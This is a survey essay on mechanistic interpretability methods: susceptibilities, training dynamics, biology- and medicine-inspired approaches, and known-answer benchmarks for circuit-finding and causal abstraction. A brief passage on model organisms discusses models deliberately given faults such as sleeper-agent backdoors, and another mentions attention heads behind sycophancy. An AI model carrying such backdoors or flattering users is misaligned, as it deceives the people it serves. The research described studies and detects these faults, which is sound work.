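The new text can be a single token in its context. Suppose the cloud contains two equally likely versions of a head. One raises the overall loss by 0.1 and the token's loss by 0.3, and the other raises them by 0.3 and 0.9. The values of $\Delta L$ are 0.2 and 0.6, apart from a constant that doesn't matter, and the susceptibility is −0.02. After subtracting each head's average, the researchers read a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, since damage to the head makes the token less likely, and a positive value as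 a sign that the head hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues measured this for many tokens in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The largest pattern accounted for over 95% of the variance in each layer. It was nearly the same for every head and separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four copies of the model, which were trained from different random starts. This circuit continues repeated sequences (after "the cat … the", it predicts "cat"). Earlier ablation experiments had already identified it, so the method passed a small test with a known answer. A third pattern matched the heads for closing brackets less clearly.

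### Watching structure form

Researchers can repeat the method throughout training because it works on any saved copy of a network. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) did this with the same small transformer. Early on, the heads responded almost identically, and a single pattern accounted for 98.8% of the variance. By the end, its share had fallen to 95.2%, as heads came to respond differently to different kinds of token. Tokens in repeated sequences moved away from the rest while the induction circuit was forming. Spaces and line breaks also moved away, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. An ablation study probably would not have found this structure, because it needs a behaviour to test.

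*Patterning* (2026) reverses the process. The researchers made the induction circuit form earlier or later by changing how much weight each piece of training data received. On an artificial task about balanced brackets, they also influenced which of two algorithms the network learned. These experiments are stronger evidence than the patterns alone because they show that the measured responses help predict the effects of training on different data.

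### From 14 million parameters to 27 billion

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured the responses of Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters. The clusters often reflect a token's role rather than its identity. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall in different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" fall together. About half the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a slightly larger model, so two different methods find some of the same structure. The clusters also held together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers searched those larger models directly, they found only between 241 and 358 clusters, although a more capable model should have learned more patterns. They suspect the count was lower because sampling and measuring distances become harder in larger models.

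The largest application so far is to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Such models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculated how each training example would affect this bias in a model based on Gemma 2 9B, reweighted the examples and trained the model again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard questions, where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones, where the better answer did. The overall score hardly changed. With a more detailed target, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on the hard questions and fell by only 5.6 on the easy ones, but the score on a separate benchmark fell by 4.3 points.

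The same weights also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without any new measurements. The method is clearly useful at this scale, but the researchers measured the data's effect on benchmark scores, not on particular components, so the result provides little evidence about the mechanism behind the bias.

### An independent test on a known circuit

Most of this work comes from a small group of connected researchers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide a valuable outside check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to find the 26 components of Pythia-1B that matter most for closing nested brackets, then estimated the learning coefficient of each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They expected components that matter more to have less freedom to change.

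The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a simpler measure, the average curvature of the loss, had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. But their correlation with the typical component's importance was almost as high (0.50), so most of this agreement reflects a trend across the whole model.

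Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of sampling the cloud of networks. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. When the weights were held close enough to their trained values to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the researchers' starting assumptions. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampler, and Baker and colleagues call the sampler's quality the main limitation of their method. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples within the region where predictions stay the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. This weakens the case for the more elaborate theory, at least for measuring single components close to the trained weights.

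### A mechanics of learning

Some physicists and computer scientists want a general theory of how neural networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which would use a network's architecture, data and learning rule to predict how training proceeds. They point out that the equations of training are fully known and every quantity is measurable, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. To show that the complexity is manageable, they cite simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size.

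A network with two weights shows what an exact solution can explain. Let the output be $abx$ and let training push the product $p = ab$ towards 2. If $a$ and $b$ start equal and training takes very small steps on the squared error, then, with suitable units of time,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(2 - p).$$

$p$ grows at a rate of 0.04 when it is 0.01 and at a rate of 2, fifty times as fast, when it reaches 1. An observer would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, although the data and the training rule never changed. So an ability can appear suddenly without anything special happening at that moment.

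Simon and colleagues see this work as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Interpretability researchers identify structures in particular models, and a theory of training could explain why certain structures keep appearing. The theory would mostly predict averages, such as the loss of a model of a given size, and an investigator could not use these to find which heads produced a strange answer. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory will leave out much of the detail, and they expect it to break down for many small, handcrafted systems. Belief-state researchers have made their most exact predictions about systems of this kind.

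## The case for methods from biology and medicine

Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning, and some researchers and philosophers take this to mean that the field should use biology's methods. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that "neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Nobody designs a network's mechanism, so researchers have no blueprint to consult.

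They call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses observation and experiment to study mathematical functions, even though researchers can already read every number in those functions. They recommend studying networks the way naturalists study complex systems. This approach depends on their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false, the approach would only produce a growing list of observations.

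### Describing before explaining

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as they would study organisms. Most tools for explaining AI answer a narrow question about a particular output, and Kästner and Crook doubt that such answers will ever add up to an account of the whole system. They recommend a routine from the life sciences in which researchers break a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part (localisation), and rebuild the system from their account to see whether it behaves the same way (recomposition).

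Their example is the work of Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The team first sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what activates them, such as lines or colour contrasts. Like a naturalist classifying specimens, they described the neurons without proposing a theory. They then followed the connections back from the curve neurons and proposed that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. To check whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects rather than curves in general, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference.

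Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the proposed algorithm. The handmade detector responded to images much as the original did, even though the original circuit has about 50,000 parameters. This step is the most convincing, because a badly mistaken account would probably not have produced a working copy.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers usually start looking for a mechanism by carefully describing the behaviour. For a language model, that means mapping edge cases and patterns of failure as well as recording a benchmark score. They also question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. A biologist can study an organism, its organs or its cells, and no one level is the correct one. On this view, the broader and narrower features that sparse autoencoders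 give under different settings can both be useful for different purposes, although researchers often worry about this variation. That seems right about the level of detail, but a decomposition can still get the steps wrong, as a transcoder does when it skips part of a computation.

Systematic description is already common. The neuron audits of Qwen and the 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia, both described earlier, are natural history in this sense.

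### Knocking out one gene, then two

To find out what a gene does, biologists can delete it and see what goes wrong. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes ablating an attention head as "loosely similar" to deleting a gene. But deleting a single gene often reveals little. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017) report in *TheCellMap.org* that only about 20% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential under standard conditions. This is probably because evolution has given cells extensive protection against damage.

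Yeast researchers therefore delete genes in pairs. If the two single mutants grow at fractions $f_a$ and $f_b$ of the normal rate, the double mutant should grow at $f_a f_b$ if the genes act independently. The interaction is the difference between that and the observed growth:

$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a f_b.$$

Suppose the single mutants grow at 0.9 and 0.8, so the double mutant is expected to grow at 0.72. If it grows at only 0.3, the interaction is −0.42. A negative interaction often means that both genes support the same essential process, for instance by covering for each other. If the double mutant instead grows at 0.8, the interaction is +0.08. This can happen when the genes belong to one nonessential protein complex, because once losing one part has broken the complex, losing another does no further harm.

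Researchers have made about 23 million double mutants in this way and found roughly 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Genes with similar lists of interactions often have related functions, so researchers can use these lists to guess what an unfamiliar gene does. Usaj and colleagues give the example of *FYV8*, an uncharacterised gene whose interactions resemble those of genes for folding proteins and building the cell wall.

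Researchers have run a small-scale counterpart of the yeast experiments on neural networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* re-examined the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three Name Mover heads again did little damage (0.28 out of a logit difference of 2.57), but ablating them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which is what yeast geneticists call a negative interaction.

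The paper also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Its method, which looks for heads that matter more once the Name Movers are removed, identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, doing similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the Name Movers specifically, not a general response to damage.

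Other experiments give mixed evidence on how common such interactions are. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed pairs of attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found three heads that could substitute for one another. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of important neurons in a Llama model and found noisy interactions that didn't add up to a consistent correction.

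*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in pairs and triples from a model trained on single-cell data. Removing two features had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 56–59%. The paper calls this redundancy, but a yeast geneticist would expect the opposite from true backups, with little harm from deleting one and a lot from deleting both. These results look more like positive interactions, where the features' effects overlap. Usaj and colleagues warn that most positive interactions in yeast don't connect functionally related genes, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of how the features are organised.

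A complete map is feasible for some components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, far fewer than the yeast researchers tested. Mapping its 36,864 MLP neurons would require testing about 679 million pairs, each on many prompts. The idea of using such a map to predict the function of an unlabelled component, as with *FYV8*, still rests largely on analogy. In the closest existing work, Baker and colleagues group heads by how they respond to changes in the data, without using knockouts.

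### Model organisms

Biologists study yeast, flies and mice partly because they can control the conditions and repeat the experiment. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) similarly argues that model organisms are useful in AI safety because researchers can control the causes, not because the models closely represent real systems. In AI, a model organism is usually a model that researchers have deliberately given a particular fault, such as the sleeper agent with its planted backdoor. Small networks trained on artificial tasks serve a similar purpose.

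Researchers use both kinds widely, but it is still unclear whether the findings carry over to ordinary models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an altered model should reliably show the planted behaviour and keep the original model's general abilities. It lists what earlier projects measured, including whether written reasoning and activations stayed natural. Six of these projects, including the sleeper agent study, reported the planted behaviour, but none fully reported general chat ability, and only one clearly reported how natural the activations were.

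This gap matters because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that an altered model's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A method that finds a fault in one altered model might therefore miss the same fault in another, so success on one model is weak evidence that the method would find a fault nobody planted. A later section covers audits of such models.

### Symptoms, diagnosis and treatment

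*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical discipline for AI. Jeong, a physician, compares current interpretability to anatomy, since knowing where the liver is doesn't enable a doctor to distinguish hepatitis from cirrhosis. The proposed discipline separates a model's "Core", meaning its weights, from its "Shell", meaning its instructions and surroundings. For example, a model might invent facts because its training data contained errors, or because it was instructed to answer whether or not it had the information. Retraining would suit the first case, and rewriting the instructions would suit the second.

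Doctors deal with this problem through differential diagnosis. They list the conditions that could cause a symptom and choose tests on which those conditions would give different results. Suppose a user writes, "I think it's Houston. What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the model answers "Houston". The right answer is Austin. There are at least three possible internal causes:

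- Missing fact: the weights don't store Austin as the capital of Texas.
- Broken step: the fact is there, but the model doesn't get from Dallas to Texas.
- Override: the model reaches Austin internally, but the user's suggestion outweighs it.

A researcher could supply Texas by patching in its activations from another prompt. They could also block the suggestion by replacing the activations on those words with ones from a neutral sentence. The table shows the answer to expect under each cause.

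| Cause | Supply Texas | Block the suggestion | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Broken step | Austin | Wrong | Austin |
| Override | Wrong | Austin | Austin |
| Broken step and override | Wrong | Wrong | Austin |

If there is only one fault, supplying Texas corrects the answer only if that fault is a broken step, and blocking the suggestion corrects it only if the fault is an override. If neither test corrects the answer, the fact may be missing, or there may be both a broken step and an override. The researcher therefore also needs to make both changes at once, because testing one at a time can hide the cause, as with the yeast.

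The researcher also needs to check, as a control, that supplying California with the suggestion blocked produces "Sacramento". If it doesn't, the patch may have failed, and a wrong answer after supplying Texas would mean little. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they were explaining a correct answer. In this simple case, the researcher could learn much of the same information by deleting the suggestion from the prompt and asking directly for the capital of Texas. Interventions are more useful when rewording the prompt would change too many things at once.

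The diagnosis would also affect the remedy. If the model lacks a fact, it needs further training or an edit to its weights. If it fails at an intermediate step, having it write out that step might be enough. If it overrides its own answer to defer to the user, it needs training to defer less.

#### What the clinical frameworks have produced

Jeong has built a tool called Neural MRI that presents existing techniques under the names of medical scans. Its "fMRI" records activations, and its "DTI" is activation patching with added noise. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise can exaggerate how localised a function is. Jeong scanned three model families on the prompt "The capital of France is" and disrupted their components one at a time, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In Gemma, none of the 30 disruptions changed the answer before tuning, but 8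 out of 24 did afterwards. In Llama, the number fell from 4 to 2 out of 24, and in Qwen it stayed at 3.

Jeong concludes that a scan can predict whether tuning will make a model more fragile. The evidence is thin because it covers only three model families and one prompt, and Jeong fitted the explanation to the same results. Gemma's change is also hard to interpret because the untuned model, though perfectly stable, continued the prompt with "a" instead of "Paris".

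*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) offers a 13-part template for case reports on model behaviour, including a section for differential diagnosis, and 20 example cases. One case is a controlled experiment in which instructions overrode a model's usual cooperation in games. Nobody has independently replicated any of the 20. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) draws on psychiatry to list 32 disorders, such as "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for a model stuck in repetitive reasoning. It presents the comparison as an analogy and does not claim that machines suffer from mental illness.

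Much of this remains analogy, as Jeong acknowledges. The scans work as software, but the proposed behavioural profile has been designed and not yet validated on a large scale. Tools for diagnosing a model's instructions, tracing how they interact with its weights, and following changes over time exist only as concepts, and the theory of treatment is untested. Developers already retrain models and rewrite prompts, but research on these frameworks hasn't shown that their diagnoses lead to better choices.

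### Labels without mechanisms

A diagnostic label can rename a symptom while seeming to explain it. *Psychopathia Machinalis* includes a test case from 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It lists "Cross-Session Context Shunting", defined as leaking data between users' sessions, as a possible diagnosis. The cause was a bug in ordinary caching software, so the label adds nothing and points investigators towards the wrong system.

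The framework's supporters can reply that shared labels at least help people compare cases. In a pilot study, 12 people each diagnosed 20 cases, and on average they chose the most common answer 83.8% of the time. But they had only three options per case, and each person's vote helped determine the most common answer.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how unreliable such categories can be. The study classified wrong answers that 12 models gave to mathematics problems in 11 languages. One category, "Compositional Collapse", covered cases where a model noted a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. About half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the classifier assigned the first that fitted. Changing the order of the checks moved the share of failures labelled "Compositional Collapse" from 26.4% to 76.4%.

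Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. An AI classifier and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on which answers were wrong (0.932) but barely at all on which were cases of collapse (0.093). Some apparent failures of reasoning weren't the models' fault, because the Bengali and Chinese translations of one pair of problems had lost an essential clause.

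The defenders' best evidence comes from the same study. Two sets of native speakers agreed fairly well (0.659) on cases they found clear. When the AI classifier received the human raters' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Careful definitions can therefore make a category reliable, but this doesn't identify an internal cause.

Jeong replies that doctors, too, often described a condition before explaining it. They first recognised AIDS from a cluster of case reports about unusual infections in young men. This is a good argument for recording cases in a standard form. It also suggests treating each label as something to investigate with further tests, like those in the Dallas example.

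### No population and no evolutionary history

Doctors know what a normal blood test looks like because they have tested many people with broadly similar bodies. There are far fewer language model families, and they differ in design. In Jeong's scans, activity was spread across all of Gemma's layers but concentrated in Llama's first two MLP blocks. Which model looks abnormal depends on which one is taken as the standard.

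Jeong proposes comparing a model with itself, for example before and after tuning. This can detect a change but can't help judge a fault that was there from the start. Researchers can also create a population by training the same design from many random starts, but this is practical only for small models. Kästner and Crook add that developers increasingly use similar architectures, and that systems that solve the same hard tasks efficiently may converge on similar mechanisms. If so, findings about one model would partly apply to others, but researchers have to check this for each mechanism.

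Neural networks also lack the evolutionary history that biologists use to identify a part's purpose. Biologists can say that the heart is for pumping blood, and not for making a thumping sound, because pumping helped ancestors survive. Without such a history, an observed effect of a network component might have no purpose at all. Training is a partial substitute, since it keeps changes that reduce the error. But the error measures the performance of the whole network, so a component can remain as a harmless by-product, like the unused difference $d$ in the toy network.

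Kästner and Crook point out that developers know a network's architecture, training data, learning algorithm and objective, whereas biologists have to reconstruct an organism's past from incomplete evidence. Researchers who saved copies of a network during training can watch a component form, as Cammarata did with the neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". They can also test directly whether one kind of text caused the component to form, by retraining a small network without that text and seeing whether the component still appears.

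## Whether the methods recover the true mechanism, and only one

Even researchers who have watched a component form during training can be wrong about what it does. They can check how often a method gives wrong answers by running a known-answer test, in which they apply the method to a system whose mechanism they already know. The method should also rule out false accounts of that system. Otherwise, researchers who apply it to an unfamiliar network can't tell whether the account they found is correct.

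### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The simulation tracks all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit, whose adders are made of simple logic gates. A good method should lead towards that description.

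The "behaviours" were the opening seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and one game for 186. Forcing on any one of the other transistors, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

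The 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that any program might need, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. If Donkey Kong were the only game that subtracted two numbers before its first frame, the transistors for subtraction would look specific to Donkey Kong.

The other analyses also found patterns, some of them real:

| Analysis | Result | How it compares with the known design |
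|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The chip has one physical type, though some groups share a job, such as storing values |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors switch on more often at certain screen brightnesses | The five published examples have no direct role in brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in brains | The pattern doesn't reveal what the transistors compute |
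| Average activity by region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | Correct, but in Pitfall the analysis missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Correct, but this says little about how the chip processes information |

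None of these results revealed the adders, the registers or the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a complete wiring diagram, so more data would not have helped.

Jonas and Kording suggest two approaches that might have helped them understand the microprocessor. One is to isolate a single computation, for example by making the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation, so that a lesion would reveal something more specific. The other is to start with a better theory, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Interpretability researchers already do both. Wang and colleagues studied thousands of sentences with the same structure, and causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm. The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence against trusting the patterns that general-purpose analyses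 find in a broad behaviour, but much weaker evidence against targeted patching, which Jonas and Kording didn't try.

### Transformers with a known program

A closer test uses a transformer that runs a known program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how researchers write the program in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and then use a compiler called Tracr to turn it into weights. Compiled weights look quite different from trained ones, so for InterpBench, a collection of test models, researchers trained new transformers to carry out the same computation through the same circuit with more natural weights.

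For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind to do the indirect object task from the Mary and John sentences. Each circuit-finding method ranks the model's connections by importance. The researchers score the ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

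They also ran the methods on ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. There they could only measure faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the model does. To avoid picking one circuit size, they measured $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and took the area between the resulting curve and 1:

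$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\, dk.$$

Here $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit, and 0 is the best possible score. If circuits recovered nothing until they contained half the connections, then improved steadily, the score would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
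|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, derivatives averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, derivatives averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
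| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask that removes unneeded connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, which is well above chance but far too low to reconstruct the circuit reliably. In a model with 1,000 connections, 50 of which form the circuit, this score means that the average true connection ranks below about 180 of the 950 false ones. Small differences in this column mean little, since the random ranking scored 0.44 when it should score about 0.5.

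Faithfulness was a poor guide to accuracy. Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can't predict what happens when many are removed together. Information flow routes found unfaithful circuits in GPT-2 small but scored 0.71 on the known one. The known circuit is in a different model from GPT-2 small, so the comparison isn't exact. But someone with only the faithfulness scores would have trusted exact patching on GPT-2 small and had no way to notice the problem.

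The benchmark's successor has the same gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One averages the rankings from four existing methods, and another discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the data. Both did well on ordinary models, but the results don't include a score on the known circuit for any of the new methods.

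The averaged ranking did best on a second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, scoring 2.43 for GPT-2 small. The full model scores 1, so on average these circuits' output favored the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model's did. A method can raise this score by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, even though those components are part of the mechanism.

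According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing how researchers ablate the rest of the network can reverse the ranking of the methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of the components they selected, which lets the circuit use connections that the method never identified. The same paper notes doubts about whether results on artificial models carry over to ordinary ones. Testing a method on a simple known circuit can reveal a problem, but a method that passes could still fail on a language model.

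### Finding a variable

The benchmark's other half tests whether methods can find where a model stores one variable of a proposed algorithm. Researchers copy the value stored there from one input into another, and the score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. Copying the "carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

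The table gives average accuracy across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B for three variables: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the continent of a city, and the one carried in addition. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, who tested two extensions of distributed alignment search (DAS).

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole hidden state | 46% | 53% | 35% |
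| Selected SAE features | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| Selected coordinates of the hidden state | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| DAS | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | not tested | 84% | 53% |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81% | 83% | not tested |

SAE features did slightly worse than the hidden state's own coordinates. This is a poor result for SAEs, since nothing in the architecture suggests that single coordinates should mean anything. It doesn't settle the dispute about features and MLP neurons, because these coordinates aren't MLP neurons. DAS had an advantage because, unlike the SAEs, it learned its directions from the proposed algorithm.

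The scores for the carried one may be low because the methods missed the variable or because Llama has no such variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, and Llama may do something similar. Unless researchers already know the true mechanism, they can't tell from a low score whether the method is weak or the hypothesis is wrong.

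The high scores for the extended versions of DAS are also hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might itself compute the variable rather than find it in the model, just as a probe that can square numbers will find a product that the toy network never computes.

### Agreement with an earlier explanation

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests attribution graphs on GPT-2 small. The model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a cutoff that depends on the starting year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, traced this prompt, and measured how much each influential feature promoted each possible ending year for every possible starting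 year.

The graph did contain features for larger numbers, but the most influential one for the answer 18 mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the reverse of the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

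Part of the difference may be because Goodfire used a single prompt to select features, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Goodfire also chose especially clear features by hand and gave no overall score for how much of the earlier mechanism it recovered. A more basic problem is that the "known" mechanism was itself an interpretability result, so where the two accounts differ, either could be wrong. This makes the work a useful comparison between methods, but not a test against a known answer.

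### Two accounts that both pass

Even if the known answer scores perfectly, a rival account might score just as well. The toy network, for example, computes the sum $s$ and difference $d$ of its inputs and outputs $2s$, so it adds and then doubles. In the false account, it doubles each input and then adds the results. With inputs 3 and 4, the hidden state is (7, −1), and both doubled inputs can be found in it, because $s + d = 6$ and $s - d = 8$.

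To test the false account, a researcher can replace the 6 with 10, the corresponding value from a run on 5 and 4, and hold the 8 fixed. The hidden state becomes (9, 1) and the output is 18, which is both 10 + 8, as "double, then add" predicts, and twice 9, as "add, then double" predicts. The same happens with every other pair of inputs, so both accounts get an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

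A nonlinear step would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the network set negative values of $s$ and $d$ to zero before the final multiplication, and received only inputs of zero or more. Inputs of 3 and 4 would then give (7, 0), and so would 2 and 5. The hidden state would no longer contain the separate values that "double, then add" requires, so that account would fail, while "add, then double" would still pass. The nonlinear functions in a real network's MLPs can rule out some rival accounts in this way, but researchers can't assume they rule out all of them.

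### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival accounts of how a small network computes its output. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

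The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

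They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could hold its variables. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each algorithm. So these tests didn't determine which intermediate values the network computes or where it computes them.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the improvement stopped at about four.

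These counts exaggerate the difficulty for real models in one respect. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has very few chances to be wrong, and a circuit passes the test if it gives the right answers, even if it includes an unnecessary neuron. Such a circuit would fail the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic puzzles. It is unknown whether the problem is as severe in language models.

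### Untrained networks that pass the test

The worst case for causal abstraction is a theorem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible function to align a network with an algorithm, then every algorithm that solves the task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
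- different inputs always produce different hidden states at every layer;
- some hidden state at every layer would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.

If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible alignment can map each state back to its input and calculate the algorithm's variables from that input. After a swap, it can map the new variables to a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. All of the algorithm's computation then happens in the alignment. In the toy network, the alignment could map (7, −1) back to inputs 3 and 4, then calculate the variables of any algorithm from them.

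Sutter and colleagues tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and an algorithm for the indirect object task that first decides which of two orders the names come in. With a nonlinear alignment, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The alignment also worked on small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

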